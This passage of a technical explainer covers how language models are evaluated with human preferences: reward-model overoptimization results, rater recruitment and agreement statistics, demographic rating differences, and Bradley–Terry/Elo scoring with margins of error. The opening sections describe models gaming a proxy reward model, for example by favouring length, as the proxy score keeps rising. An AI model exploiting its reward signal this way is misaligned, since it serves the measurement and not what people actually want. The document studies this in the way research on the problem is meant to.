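| 60,000 | 10.00 | 3.16 | 0.66 |

The peak is at d = α / (2β), which is 2 in this example. Choosing from more than about 147 answers makes the result worse, and with about 24 million, the selected answer would be no better than one picked at random. The proxy score would keep rising throughout. For reinforcement learning, the peak is at d = e^(α/β − 1).

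Gao and colleagues chose the best-of-n formula when they had seen results only up to n = 1,000, and it then correctly predicted the results up to n = 60,000.

Gao and colleagues suggest two reasons why the gold score lags behind the proxy score. The first is noise. If the proxy score is true quality plus random error, the highest-scoring answer owes its score partly to luck. When quality and error are both normally distributed with equal variance, only half of an apparent gain is real. Such noise can shrink a gain but cannot turn it into a loss, so it does not explain the decline after the peak. They attribute that decline mainly to the second reason, which is that some answers are unlike any in the proxy's training data. If longer answers were always better in that data, for example, the proxy will keep giving longer answers higher scores after extra length has stopped helping.

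Gao and colleagues' sample answers to the riddle "What is full of holes but still holds water?" show both the effect and the method's limits. The best of 10 answers, by proxy score, was "A sponge". The best of 100 was a sentence about a tornado, which had a much higher proxy score and a much lower gold score. But the best of 30,000 was a claim about potholes, which the gold model scored slightly above the sponge, though most people would prefer the sponge. The researchers acknowledge that their setup leaves out any mismatch between the labels and what people really want. The formulas describe how well a proxy imitates a labeler that is assumed to be always right.

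The KL penalty did not improve the best achievable gold score at a given distance from the starting model. It had the same effect as stopping training earlier, although Gao and colleagues caution that this may depend on their settings. Overoptimization can also occur without a separate reward model. In *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms*, Rafailov, Chittepu and colleagues (2024) studied methods that train a language model directly on preference pairs. They found that the reinforcement learning formula also fits those methods when win rates judged by GPT-4 replace the gold score.

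### Larger reward models

In Gao and colleagues' experiments, β fell steadily as the proxy reward model grew, so larger reward models tolerated more optimization. The size of the language model being trained made little difference to how much it overoptimized.

A study of story writing also found benefits from larger reward models. In *Scaling Laws for Generative Reward Models*, Raychev, Lile and Rafailov (2026) used language models as reward models to choose the better of two stories. The gold standard was a fixed evaluator with 32 billion parameters, which they had trained on Reddit votes. With a story writer of 4 billion parameters, larger reward models, up to 14 billion parameters, generally led to stories that the evaluator scored higher, so a reward model can usefully be larger than the model it trains.

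A reward model's accuracy was a poorer guide than its size to how good a writer it would train. Reward models that reasoned before giving a verdict agreed with the gold evaluator more often on a fixed test than those that answered immediately, but the latter trained better writers in seven of eight matched settings, and clearly better ones in five. In another experiment, a reward model with 79.2% accuracy trained a better writer than a later version of itself with 82.3%. *PEBS* cites a similar result from 2025, a rank correlation of only 0.08 to 0.31 between a reward model's accuracy and that of the language model it trained. The 2.8-point gap in InstructGPT's cross-validation is therefore weak evidence of how much labelers' quirks affected the final model.

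By the end of training, the writers' scores had also fallen from their peak, by an average of 60 rating points with reward models that answered immediately and 130 with those that reasoned. Larger reward models did not eliminate overoptimization. The gold evaluator's scores also missed some flaws. In one setting, 94% of the outputs from a highly rated version of the writer began with the same line. A human rater comparing two stories for one prompt could not notice this repetition, so an ordinary win rate would not reflect it either.

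### More labels and fresh labels

Additional labels help, but by less and less. In *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026) prove that, in a simplified model of preference training, the gain in quality is at most:

σ √(2 min{K, log(1 + 2pM)})

M is the number of comparisons, K is the limit on KL divergence, σ is the spread in quality among possible answers, and p is the share of those answers that are relevant to a given prompt. The logarithm appears because training on comparisons resembles picking the best of a large sample. Each comparison adds at most two answers to the sample, and finding one better than the current best takes more and more tries. The smaller of the two terms sets the limit, so with few comparisons, letting the model move further from its starting point achieves nothing and risks overoptimization.

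Aouad and colleagues tested this with a 70-billion-parameter gold model and between 600 and 300,000 comparisons (M), measuring the gain on 128 held-out prompts. A curve based on the square root of log M explained about 95% to 99% of the variation in the best achievable gain, while a straight line in M explained only about half. A 500-fold increase in M raised the square root of log M only from 2.5 to 3.6. The pattern also held when they added random noise that reversed about a third of the labels. More comparisons tend to average out random mistakes but not errors of taste that labelers share, because each new label is likely to repeat those.

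Fresh labels, which are judgments of the latest model's answers, address a different weakness. As a language model improves, it produces answers unlike those its reward model learned from. Bai and colleagues therefore collected new comparisons and retrained both models about once a week. To check that the benefit did not come only from having more data, they trained one assistant on 44,000 older comparisons and another on the same number, two-thirds of which came from later, better models. Workers preferred the second assistant.

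Gao and colleagues estimated from their formula that dividing the total distance d equally among k rounds of fresh labels raises the gold score by βd log k, if α and β stay constant. The second round adds 0.69βd, and the fourth adds only 0.29βd.

Wolf, Kirk and Musolesi (2025), in *Reward Model Overoptimisation in Iterated RLHF*, later ran four such rounds, with a 7-billion-parameter reward model as the labeler. Overoptimization tended to decrease with each round, but for most methods the gains shrank after the third, and a small amount remained after the fourth with every design. Training each new reward model on the labels from all rounds worked far better than the alternatives. Restarting from the original language model each round was the safest choice, because models that continued from the previous round often failed to recover from early overoptimization. The language model had only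 410 million parameters, so the number of useful rounds may differ for large assistants.

Wolf and colleagues treated their simulated labeler's judgments as correct by definition. Human labelers can be wrong, and new labels from the same team only train the reward model to match that team's judgments more closely. A developer still needs outside raters to find out whether the team's preferences are unusual.

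## Who the raters are and how far they agree

Developers recruit raters in very different ways, and even carefully chosen raters often disagree about which of two answers is better. They disagree partly because they make mistakes and partly because they want different things from a model.

### Two ways of recruiting

OpenAI chose its training labelers for InstructGPT with a four-part test. Candidates marked text they considered sensitive, meaning likely to provoke strong negative feelings, and ranked several answers to customer prompts. Ouyang and colleagues compared both sets of judgments with their own and looked for about 75% agreement. Candidates also wrote answers to a few delicate prompts, which the researchers scored from 1 to 7, looking for about a 6. They treated these thresholds as soft cutoffs. Finally, candidates listed the topics and cultural groups for which they felt able to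 recognize sensitive speech, because the researchers wanted a team that covered many groups but could not legally hire people by demographic criteria.

The researchers then trained the contractors, wrote detailed instructions and answered questions about hard cases in a shared chat room. They kept the team to about 40 people to stay in close contact. Under the instructions, for example, a good answer to a user who asks why Hillary Clinton went to jail corrects the false premise instead of just calling the matter unclear. Guidance like this makes raters more consistent, but some of the consistency reflects the researchers' own preferences, because OpenAI also selected people who already agreed with its researchers.

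Bai and colleagues at Anthropic gave their workers more freedom, mostly letting them decide for themselves what "helpful" and "harmful" meant. The researchers did tell them that lying isn't helpful, and discussed difficult cases with them on Slack. They invited US-based workers from Amazon Mechanical Turk (MTurk), an online marketplace for small tasks. About 20 of these workers produced roughly 80% of the data, so the researchers read samples of their conversations and kept the people whose dialogues were sophisticated and varied. They guessed that people who write well and hold interesting conversations would also judge answers well. They then added workers from Upwork with similar light vetting, bringing the regular team to about 30.

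Bai and colleagues also tried having workers review one another's conversations, but agreement was a poor guide to quality. Workers who chose difficult subjects got lower agreement scores because the two responses were harder to tell apart, so dismissing people with low scores would have punished them for asking harder questions.

Neither team was representative of the people who use language models. Of the 19 InstructGPT contractors who answered a voluntary survey, about three-quarters were under 35 and 89% had a university degree. The most common nationalities were Filipino and Bangladeshi, at 22% each, followed by American at 17%.

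### How often the raters agreed

The simplest measure is raw agreement, the share of items on which two raters give the same judgment:

| Raters | Raw agreement |
|---|---|
| InstructGPT's training labelers, with one another | 72.6 ± 1.5% |
| InstructGPT's held-out labelers, with one another | 77.3 ± 1.3% |
| Anthropic's researchers, with its crowdworkers | About 63% |

Two raters choosing between two answers at random would agree half the time, so 72.6% agreement is a little less than halfway from chance to perfect agreement, and 63% is about a quarter of the way.

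The 63% is not directly comparable with the other two figures because it measures agreement between two different groups, on only about 320 comparisons. Bai and colleagues suspected that these comparisons were unusually hard, since their reward model also did several points worse on them than on the full test set. But their dataset left out comparisons in which a worker chose only the weakest preference available, which should have made agreement easier.

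InstructGPT's unscreened held-out labelers agreed with one another more often than the training labelers did, by 4.7 points, which is more than the margins of error would explain. They may have judged easier comparisons, or they may have relied more on a simple cue such as length. Higher agreement doesn't necessarily mean better judgment, since labelers who always picked the longer answer would agree perfectly and still be wrong much of the time.

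### Correcting for chance

Raw agreement is especially misleading when one judgment is much more common than the other. In an invented example, two raters check the same 100 answers and flag any that are inappropriate for a customer assistant:

| | Second rater flags it | Second rater does not |
|---|---|---|
| First rater flags it | 1 | 4 |
| First rater does not | 4 | 91 |

They agree on 92 of the 100 answers. But each rater flags only 5%, so two people who flagged answers at random at that rate would agree 0.05 × 0.05 + 0.95 × 0.95 = 90.5% of the time. Cohen's kappa, a statistic for two raters, corrects for this:

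κ = (pₒ − pₑ) / (1 − pₑ)

Here pₒ is the observed agreement and pₑ is the agreement expected by chance. Kappa is 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for agreement no better than chance. In this example it is (0.92 − 0.905) / (1 − 0.905), or about 0.16. The low value points to a real problem, because the raters agreed on only one of the nine answers that at least one of them flagged. If each rater had flagged half of the answers, the same 92% agreement would have given a kappa of 0.84.

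Krippendorff's alpha works for any number of raters, even if some skip some items. Its formula is α = 1 − Dₒ/Dₑ, where Dₒ is the observed disagreement and Dₑ is the disagreement expected by chance. On a rating scale, it can count a 6 against a 7 as a smaller disagreement than a 1 against a 7. For the 100 answers above, alpha is also about 0.16. A negative alpha means raters disagree more than they would by chance.

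*Artificial Intelligence Can Match Domain Experts in Evidence Extraction and Critical Appraisal* (2026) reports on three experts who answered 336 multiple-choice questions about research papers on microbes and cancer. At least two of the three agreed on 92% of the questions, but alpha was only 0.34. The gap is partly due to alpha's correction for chance agreement and partly due to the loose standard of two out of three, which three raters would always meet on a yes/no question.

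For preference comparisons, chance agreement depends on how testers record the choices. If they record "left" or "right" and shuffle the positions, it is about 50%. If they record which model won, and each rater prefers model A on 85% of the prompts, it is 74.5%. Two raters could then agree on about three-quarters of the prompts even if they agreed only by chance on which ones model B handled better.

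### Error or a difference of values

Agreement of 72.6% could have very different causes. The table shows three simple possibilities and what would happen if testers replaced each single judgment with a majority vote of three raters:

| Cause of disagreement | How it could produce 72.6% agreement | Result of a majority vote |
|---|---|---|
| Error | Each rater independently picks the better answer about 84% of the time | The vote picks the better answer 93% of the time |
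| Near-ties | Raters all agree on 45% of comparisons and choose at random on the rest | Random choices look like a group decision |
| Different values | About 84% of raters always prefer short answers and 16% always prefer long ones | Short answers win 93% of the votes |

A vote helps in the first case but hurts in the last, where nobody has made a mistake and yet the judgments of a sixth of the raters barely affect the result. In practice, all three causes probably operate together.

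Testers can begin to separate stable preferences from guesses and slips by asking the same people to judge the same items again. A rater with a stable preference should usually repeat it, while one who guessed or slipped often will not. In *Why Expert Alignment Is Hard*, Lin, Hirota and colleagues (2026) studied nine experts who scored business proposals. About three months later, experts rescored some of the proposals. Only 37.5% of the scores were the same, and the rest had moved by one point. The repeat sample may have been tiny, since all the percentages reported are multiples of 12.5. Still, if raters change their own scores over time, testers cannot expect them to agree fully with one another.

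Testers can also have several people judge each item and record who gave which judgment. If the same people repeatedly side together, random error is unlikely to explain the disagreement. To save money, most of the InstructGPT comparisons were each labeled by only one contractor. With one rater per item, testers can still estimate an overall win rate, but they cannot see which answers divide people. A win rate of 60% could mean that nearly everyone slightly favors a model, or that 60% of people always prefer it and 40% never do.

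Averaging over more raters also makes each item's score more reliable. *How Trustworthy Are LLM-as-Judge Ratings for Interpretive Responses?* (2026) found an intraclass correlation (ICC) between 0.49 and 0.55 for a single rater. The ICC is roughly the share of the variation in ratings that comes from real differences between the items. If r is the reliability of one rater, the standard formula for the average of k raters is kr / (1 + (k − 1)r), which gives about 0.74 to 0.78 for three. The formula treats everything the raters do not share as noise, so it counts a consistent minority opinion as error. Ouyang and colleagues suggest that when a text particularly affects a minority group, testers may want to give that group's judgments more weight.

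### Differences between populations

The choice of raters can change which model is rated highest. Kirk, Whitefield and colleagues (2024) recruited 1,500 people born in 75 countries for *The PRISM Alignment Dataset* through Prolific, a company that supplies paid research participants. The participants talked with 21 models in late 2023 and rated the responses on a sliding scale. They chose their own subjects, but the researchers steered some conversations toward personal values and controversial subjects, where they expected the most disagreement.

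Google's PaLM 2 ranked four places lower among participants in the United States than it did overall. A small Llama model ranked seven places lower in Asia, and a small Mistral model ranked seven places higher in Africa. Some of this variation is probably noise, since random samples of 100 people barely separated the top ten models. Rankings also changed with the subject. Zephyr did well in conversations about controversial subjects but not in ordinary ones, while Claude 2 did the opposite. Groups that ask about different things can therefore seem to have different tastes. Kirk and colleagues reduced this problem by balancing the types of conversation. They found that people who had asked essentially the same question, such as whether God exists, still rated responses differently.

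They also simulated what happens when one group chooses a model for everyone. They drew random groups from their US sample, found each group's highest-rated model, and measured how much other people liked it. Larger groups tended to make better choices. Groups of 100 men chose models that suited the population less well than those chosen by representative groups of the same size. Groups of 100 white participants chose models that did slightly better on average across the population, but worse for people who were not white. Even the most popular model was a participant's favorite of four only 45% of the time, compared with 25% by chance.

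PRISM included only English speakers and over-represented white, Western and educated people. Its models are now old, but HUMAINE, a larger study of 28 newer models, also found differences between groups. For this study, reported in *Unpacking Human Preference for LLMs*, Petrova, Gordon and Blindow (2026) recruited 23,404 people in the United States and Britain, with quotas for age, ethnicity and political affiliation. Each participant talked with two unnamed models side by side for at least three turns and then chose between them.

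Models' ranks varied more with participants' age than with their politics or ethnicity. On average, a model's rank within an age group differed from its overall rank by 2.8 places, compared with 1.5 for political groups and 1.3 for ethnic groups. Mistral's Magistral Medium came first among Americans aged 18 to 34 but fifth among those aged 55 and over, and among Britons it came second and tenth in the same age groups. Many of the lower-ranked models were nearly tied, so a small difference in taste could move one of them several places. Participants also chose their own topics, so some of the age gap may reflect what they asked about. Petrova and colleagues work for Prolific, which has a commercial interest in showing that the choice of participants matters.

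*Operationalizing Pluralistic Values in Large Language Model Alignment* (2025) also found that participants aged 51 to 60 rated responses as less helpful than younger participants did. Black participants rated responses as more sensitive and emotionally aware than white participants did. Those results came from a statistical model that accounted for the participants' country, gender and politics.

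Pooling everyone's votes lets the largest group dominate. *Robust AI Evaluation through Maximal Lotteries* (2026) analyzed part of the HUMAINE data, in which the largest ethnic group cast 14,266 votes and the smallest cast 1,392. Petrova and colleagues corrected for uneven recruitment by weighting each group according to its share in the census. A weighted average describes the whole population better, but a small group still has little influence on it. *Robust AI Evaluation through Maximal Lotteries* therefore also estimates how often two groups prefer different models in a pair, which identifies the comparisons where a single winner misrepresents one of the groups.

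### Expert raters

As models take on professional work, testers increasingly need raters who can judge it. For GDPval, OpenAI's test of work from 44 occupations, Patwardhan and colleagues required experts to have at least four years of experience in their occupation, and those they recruited averaged 14 years. Recruits also had to pass a video interview, a background check, training and a quiz.

Each model attempted 220 tasks three times, and three experts compared each attempt with a professional's work, for a total of 1,980 comparisons per model. Each comparison took over an hour, so grading one model takes nearly a year of full-time work. The comparisons were blind, apart from clues in style such as the dashes that OpenAI's models often used.

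The 71% agreement between GDPval's experts is close to the figure for InstructGPT's contractors but is calculated differently. Each expert's judgment scores 1 for preferring the model's work, 0.5 for a tie and 0 for preferring the human's work. Agreement is 1 minus the difference between two experts' scores, so a tie and a preference for either side count as half agreement. Two people choosing at random among the three options would average 56%. Patwardhan and colleagues considered kappa and alpha less suitable for ordered scores like these, although both have versions designed for such scores.

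Experts agreed most about the weaker models, whose work was easier to distinguish from a professional's. Agreement measured on old models may therefore overstate agreement on new ones. The experts' written reasons suggest that they also disagreed because they valued different qualities. Among the 2025 models tested, Claude Opus 4.1 stood out for formatting and layout and GPT-5 for accuracy, so an expert who cared most about presentation could reasonably choose differently from one who checked the calculations.

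*Learning What Evaluators Value*, by Kitch and Shah (2026), estimates how much such differences in weighting matter in scientific peer review. Reviewers for ICLR 2026, a machine learning conference, scored each paper's soundness, presentation and contribution and gave it an overall rating. Kitch and Shah estimated how reviewers as a group turned the three scores into a rating, then applied that rule to every reviewer. In a simplified model of the conference, this would have changed nearly 16% of decisions to accept or reject a paper. The three scores stayed the same, so the changes came only from differences in how reviewers combined them.

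In other studies, agreement between experts varied greatly with the task. In *LitReview Arena* (2026), pairs of experts agreed 86% of the time about the overall usefulness of literature reviews. In *Towards Scalable Measurement of Durable Skills* (2026), experts scored conversations for skill at conflict resolution and project management, and reached a kappa of only 0.45 to 0.64 after several rounds of practice. The two experts in *What Users Cannot See* (2026) had a kappa of 0.80 when judging how much emotional-support replies soothed the user, but 0.40 when judging endorsement, with a wide 95% confidence interval of 0.04 to 0.64.

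Psychiatrists agreed little in a study of mental health advice. In *Expert Evaluation and the Limits of Human Feedback* (Jafari, Rust and colleagues, 2026), three certified psychiatrists used shared instructions to score 360 answers from four language models on eight factors. The intraclass correlation (ICC) ranged from 0.09 to 0.30, below a common minimum of 0.40. On one factor, alpha was −0.20. The psychiatrists disagreed most about suicide and self-harm.

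In interviews, the three psychiatrists attributed their scores to different approaches to treatment: one put safety first, another prioritized keeping the person engaged, and the third paid particular attention to culture. Jafari and colleagues conclude that averaging the scores produces a compromise that matches none of these approaches. The interviews suggest that the psychiatrists disagreed about values rather than scoring carelessly. But only one psychiatrist took each approach, so the study cannot show how common each is among psychiatrists. Some of the disagreement may also come from how strictly each rater used the scale, since their scores differed consistently, by as much as 1.69 points out of 5. A strict rater and a lenient one can still rank answers in the same order, so asking them to compare answers directly might have shown more agreement.

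More detailed instructions may not settle disagreements like these, because experts cannot always explain how they judge. Lin and colleagues adjusted a language model to imitate each of their nine experts. Giving it an expert's written criteria as well as their professional background made the imitation less accurate for seven of the nine. The experts wrote their criteria after scoring the proposals and may have described standards they had not applied.

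### Pay, time and chatbots

How raters are paid affects how long they spend on each judgment. Anthropic paid its MTurk workers by the task and its Upwork workers by the hour. The groups were similar in size, but the MTurk workers produced 80% to 85% of the comparisons in a typical week, partly because their pay rewarded quick conversations. Bai and colleagues found it easier to encourage very high-quality conversations with hourly pay. They tried to keep pay well above California's minimum wage and raised the rate per task when slower models made the work take longer.

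Payment by the task also discourages checking. A rater who earns $1 for a comparison that takes three minutes makes $20 an hour. Spending three more minutes looking up the claims in the answers cuts that to $10. This may be one reason raters miss factual errors, but neither OpenAI nor Anthropic tested how pay affected accuracy. In OpenAI's survey, 17 of the 19 contractors who responded agreed that their pay was fair. PRISM and HUMAINE both paid £9 an hour.

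Raters can also save time by handing the work to a chatbot. For *Can Crowdsourcing Survive the LLM Era?*, Velutharambath, Falk and colleagues (2026) surveyed 155 researchers in language technology and related subjects. Of these, 44% had noticed chatbot use in written answers they had collected from crowdworkers. The share of crowdworkers who used one could be much lower or higher. The most common warning signs were a distinctive writing style and unusually fast completion.

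Chatbot use is harder to detect in a preference evaluation, where a rater may only click on an answer and leave no writing. Asking for written reasons, as GDPval did, gives testers something to check, though a chatbot can write those too. HUMAINE used a language model to watch for careless participation, such as one-word or repeatedly pasted messages, and removed people after three warnings. This affected less than 1.6% of participants, but because the checks targeted low effort, they could easily miss someone who pasted fluent text from a chatbot.

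High agreement between raters does not rule out that they are relying on chatbots. In *LitReview Arena*, two model judges agreed with each other more than 70% of the time on every criterion, including those on which they matched the experts poorly. If many raters consulted similar chatbots, their agreement could rise even as the evaluation became a worse measure of human preferences. An unexplained jump in agreement is a reason to investigate, especially if raters are also working faster.

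## Turning judgments into scores

Testers combine thousands of raters' judgments into a score for each model. The score's meaning depends on the question the raters answered, and its precision usually depends more on the number of different prompts than on the number of judgments.

### Choices, rankings and ratings

| Format | The rater's task | Ties | Information lost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pairwise choice | Pick the better of two answers | Testers can allow ties or force a choice | How much better the answer is, and whether either is good |
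| Ranking | Put several answers in order | Answers can share a place | The size of the gaps, and whether any answer is good |
| Absolute rating | Score each answer on a fixed scale | Common, because a short scale has few scores | Small differences between answers |

Pairs taken from one ranking are not independent evidence, because a single misreading of the prompt could affect all of them. When Ouyang and colleagues trained InstructGPT's reward model on shuffled pairs from all the rankings, the model overfitted in one pass through the data. Processing all the pairs from each ranking together prevented the overfitting.

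Testers also have to decide how to count ties. Suppose model A wins 300 comparisons, loses 200 and ties 500. Counting each tie as half a win gives A a win rate of 55%, while dropping the ties gives 60% and hides that raters saw no difference in half of the comparisons. Dropping close calls, as Bai and colleagues did, also tends to push a win rate away from 50%.

A vote for the better answer also combines everything the rater cares about into one choice. *HELM Instruct* (Zhang, Mai and colleagues, 2024) illustrates this with two answers to a question about smelly gym shoes. One is two sentences long and suggests washing the shoes or using a deodorizer, while the other gives seven detailed tips. A rater could prefer the first for its brevity or the second for its thoroughness, and the vote would not show which quality mattered.

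*HELM Instruct* asked raters five questions about each answer, on helpfulness, understandability, completeness, conciseness and harmlessness. Each question had written options worth 1 to 5 points. Of the four 2023 models tested, GPT-4 scored highest overall and on helpfulness and completeness, while Claude v1.3 scored highest on understandability and harmlessness, often by a narrow margin. Unlike a win rate, the ratings also showed how far the models were from a perfect score. Many understandability scores were close to perfect, while helpfulness and conciseness scored lowest.

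Good models are hard to tell apart when their scores are all near perfect. Choosing a model based on five scores also requires deciding how much each criterion matters.

Absolute ratings also depend on each rater's standards. In *Finding Replicable Human Evaluations via Stable Ranking Probability*, Riley, Deutsch and colleagues (2024) had professional translators mark errors in machine translations. Translators who checked the same texts often gave very different scores, apparently because some considered an error minor and others considered it major. If a strict translator checks more of one system's output, that system will look worse than it is. Riley and colleagues strongly recommend having the same person check every system's translation of a given text, so that strictness affects all systems equally. Pairwise choices have this advantage automatically, because the same rater judges both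 outputs.

### The Bradley–Terry model and Elo scores

A win rate compares only two models. To put many models on one scale, even when raters have not compared every pair, testers commonly use the Bradley–Terry model. It gives each model a positive strength, s, and assumes that A's odds of beating B equal the ratio of their strengths. Odds are the probability of winning, P, divided by the probability of losing:

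P / (1 − P) = s(A) / s(B)

Solving for P gives:

P = s(A) / (s(A) + s(B))

If θ is the natural logarithm of s, this is the same as:

P = 1 / (1 + e^−(θ(A) − θ(B)))

Testers choose the model scores that make the observed votes most probable. Only differences between scores matter, so they fix one model's score as a reference point. The reward model in RLHF uses the same formula, but scores each answer instead of each model.

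Elo scores, which come from chess, express the same differences in larger numbers. If A's score is D points higher than B's, then:

P = 1 / (1 + 10^(−D/400))

Turned around, a win rate of w corresponds to a gap of:

D = 400 log₁₀(w / (1 − w))

One unit of θ is therefore 400 / ln 10, or about 174, Elo points. Bai and colleagues give the same conversion for their reward-model scores.

InstructGPT's 85% win rate over GPT-3 corresponds to 400 × log₁₀(0.85 / 0.15), or about 301 Elo points. Its 71% win rate over GPT-3 with a few-shot prompt corresponds to about 156 points. Applying the same formula to the ends of each win rate's margin of error gives ranges of 263 to 346 points and 123 to 191 points. The same increase in win rate adds more Elo points when the win rate is already high. Going from 50% to 55% adds 35 points, while going from 94% to 99% adds 320.

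The model can also predict the result of a comparison that nobody has made. GPT-3 with the few-shot prompt should, by subtraction, be about 145 points ahead of GPT-3 without it and win about 70% of the time.

Other InstructGPT results provide a check on such predictions. InstructGPT beat the supervised baseline in 73.4% of comparisons, which puts it 176 points ahead. The version of GPT-3 trained on FLAN beat the same baseline in 29.8%, which puts it 149 points behind. InstructGPT should therefore lead the FLAN version by 325 points and beat it 87% of the time. When raters compared the two directly, InstructGPT won 78 ± 4% of the time. For the T0 version, the predicted win rate was 88% and the measured rate was 79 ± 4%.

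Both predictions are about nine points too high, which is more than the margins of error explain. Ties and careless choices may be partly responsible, because they stop even a much stronger model from winning as often as its strength implies.

### When one strength per model is not enough

The Bradley–Terry model relies on several assumptions:

- **One strength per model.** A model is equally strong on every prompt and with every rater.
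- **Transitivity.** If A usually beats B and B usually beats C, then A usually beats C, and the first two win rates determine the third.
- **Connected comparisons.** A chain of comparisons links every model to every other. If raters compare A only with B, and C only with D, nothing shows how the two pairs relate.
- **Stable conditions.** The models, prompts and raters do not change during the test.

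Conditions can change unintentionally. Bai and colleagues found smaller Elo gaps between some models than in their earlier work. The main difference was a new setting for generating text, but they also suspected that the workforce had changed or that workers had come to expect more after using better models.

Two types of prompt are enough to break the first two assumptions. In this invented example, 40% of the prompts ask for code and 60% ask for other writing:

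| Comparison | First model's win rate on code | On other writing | On all prompts |
|---|---|---|---|
| A against B | 99% | 20% | 51.6% |
| B against C | 99% | 20% | 51.6% |
| A against C | 99.99% | 5.9% | 43.5% |

The Bradley–Terry model fits each type of prompt exactly, but on all prompts together, A beats B, B beats C and C beats A. If raters compare each pair equally often, the fitted scores put C first, B second and A last, which contradicts two of the three direct results. If 60% of the prompts had asked for code, A would easily beat both B and C. Separate scores for code and other writing would describe these models correctly.

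### Margins of error

*Adding Error Bars to Evals* (Miller, 2024) treats the questions in a test as a random sample of all the questions the testers could have asked. A win rate w from n independent comparisons then has a standard error of √(w(1 − w)/n), and its 95% confidence interval extends 1.96 standard errors on each side of w.

A 55% win rate on 1,000 comparisons has a margin of error of 3.1 percentage points, so the interval runs from 51.9% to 58.1%, or from 13 to 57 Elo points. The winner is probably better, but its lead could be trivial or moderate. Near 50%, a margin of 2 points requires about 2,400 comparisons and a margin of 1 point about 9,600, because halving the margin requires four times the data.

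About 500 independent comparisons would give InstructGPT's margins of error of 3 and 4 points. Either the direct comparisons covered only part of the 3,196 test prompts, or the researchers widened the margins to allow for related judgments.

Testers often compare two new models by their win rates against the same baseline. Miller recommends giving both models the same prompts and analyzing the difference on each one, because some prompts are hard for both. If the two models' scores have equal variance and a correlation of 0.5 across prompts, this halves the variance of the difference, just as doubling the number of prompts would.

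The simple formula understates the margin of error when judgments are related. On DROP, a reading test with several questions about each passage, Miller found that accounting for the shared passages tripled the standard error, from 0.44 to 1.34. No formula of this kind corrects for a developer who tests many variants of a model and reports only the best.

### More prompts or more raters

Several ratings of one prompt are related in the same way. If k raters judge each of n prompts, the judgments are worth about as much as this number of independent comparisons:

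nk / (1 + (k − 1)ρ)

Here ρ is the correlation between two raters' choices on the same prompt. If two models win equally often, the 72.6% agreement among InstructGPT's training labelers corresponds to a ρ of about 0.45. With that value, a budget of 1,000 judgments gives:

| Prompts | Raters per prompt | Equivalent independent comparisons | Margin for a 55% win rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 1 | 1,000 | 3.1 points |
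| 500 | 2 | 690 | 3.7 points |
| 200 | 5 | 357 | 5.2 points |
| 100 | 10 | 198 | 6.9 points |

Even with unlimited raters, 200 prompts would be worth no more than 444 independent comparisons.

Using more raters per prompt makes more sense when prompts are expensive to prepare. The most efficient number of raters per prompt is √(c(1 − ρ)/ρ), where c is the cost of preparing a prompt divided by the cost of one rating. If the two cost the same, the formula gives 1.1, so one rater is enough. If a prompt costs ten times as much as a rating, as it might for a long professional task, the best number is between three and four.

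Riley and colleagues reached a similar conclusion by simulating many small studies, sampling from nearly 140,000 ratings of translated passages. They checked how often a repeat study confirmed the significant differences in the first. For a fixed budget, they recommend one rating per item, though they warn that this may not hold for tasks other than translation.

*How Many Ratings per Item are Necessary for Reliable Significance Testing?* (2024) instead reports that, for a fixed budget, as many as 100 ratings per item can make results more reproducible. The best design depends on what the testers measure, so the two recommendations conflict less than they seem to.

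In *Improving Reproducibility in Evaluation through Multi-Level Annotator Modeling*, Pandita, Welty and colleagues (2026) used 350 conversations, each rated for safety by the same 123 people. They simulated one model that reproduced people's ratings and another with 30% of its ratings randomly altered. Telling the two apart took 5,000 ratings when comparing majority verdicts, but 1,000 when comparing how the ratings were distributed, with 100 raters on each of ten conversations. On a set of social media comments, by contrast, tests based on majority verdicts worked best with one rating per comment.

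Having many raters judge each item is useful for learning how opinion divides, for example over whether a reply is offensive. A win rate is an average over prompts, so adding prompts usually improves the estimate more than adding raters per prompt.

Judgments by one rater on different prompts are also related, since the rater brings the same tastes to each. In the social media data, the same people rated comments in batches of 20. When Pandita and colleagues took the batches into account, the majority-verdict test needed 2,500 ratings instead of 500. Testers who want their margin of error to cover new raters as well as new prompts need to record who made each judgment.

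### A fully crossed design

In a fully crossed design, every rater judges every model on every prompt. A strict rater or a hard prompt then lowers every model's score, so neither gives one model an advantage. Testers can also separate the effects of models, prompts and raters.

*Response drift across frontier large language models* (Aledhari, Aledhari and colleagues, 2026) used this design with 47 people, ten models and 62 questions, for a total of 29,140 ratings. Participants scored each response from 1 to 5 for how closely it matched an expert's reference answer. The researchers converted the scores to a deviation, where 0% is a perfect match. The choice of model accounted for 41% of the variation, the question for 14% and the participant for 9%. The remaining 36% was unexplained.

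Claude Sonnet 4.5 had the lowest average deviation, 47.0%, with a 95% interval of 42.7% to 51.4%. The interval is wide for an average of 2,914 ratings because the ratings cover only 62 questions. Claude's average deviation had a standard deviation of 17.6 points across questions, which gives a margin of 1.96 × 17.6 / √62 = 4.4 points on either side. Recruiting more people would barely have narrowed the interval, and halving it would have taken about 250 questions.

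This thorough design required each participant to rate 620 responses, which took about 60 hours in all. A less time-consuming version gives each rater every model's answers to only some of the prompts, as Riley and colleagues recommend.

Good balance also doesn't guarantee a good measure. Eight of the ten models had deviations of 78% to 81%, but a correct answer that took a different approach from the reference could score badly. Participants also collected their own responses from the models instead of all rating the same texts, so some of the apparent disagreement between raters may be variation in what a model wrote.

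### When two votes change the leader

A confidence interval shows how much a score might change with a new random sample, but not whether a ranking depends on a few particular votes. Huang, Shen and colleagues (2025) investigated this in *Dropping Just a Handful of Preferences Can Change Top Large Language Model Rankings*, using data from Chatbot Arena, a public website where visitors compare two unnamed models. Their method estimates how much each vote contributes to the gap between two models' scores, removes the most influential votes and refits the Bradley–Terry model. Removing two of 57,477 votes changed which model ranked first.

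In both votes, a user had preferred a much lower-ranked model, Vicuna-13b or StripedHyena-Nous-7B, to GPT-4-0125-preview. Upsets like these have a large effect because the Bradley–Terry model had given them a low probability. Without them, GPT-4-0125-preview moved ahead of another version of GPT-4, GPT-4-1106-preview. (The paper is inconsistent about which version led at first, but removing a model's losses can only help it.)

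MT-bench was much more stable. Huang and colleagues had to remove 92 of its 3,355 votes to put Claude-v1 ahead of GPT-4. They suggest that it was more stable because it uses 80 carefully written questions and skilled raters, mostly graduate students. But MT-bench compared only six models, so the top models' scores may simply have been further apart.

Another of their tests supports the second explanation. When they left out every Arena comparison involving the second-place model, changing the leader took 38 votes instead of two. Leaving out the models in second to fifth place raised the number to 63. A near-tie therefore explains much of the original result, although 63 votes is still only about 0.1% of the data.

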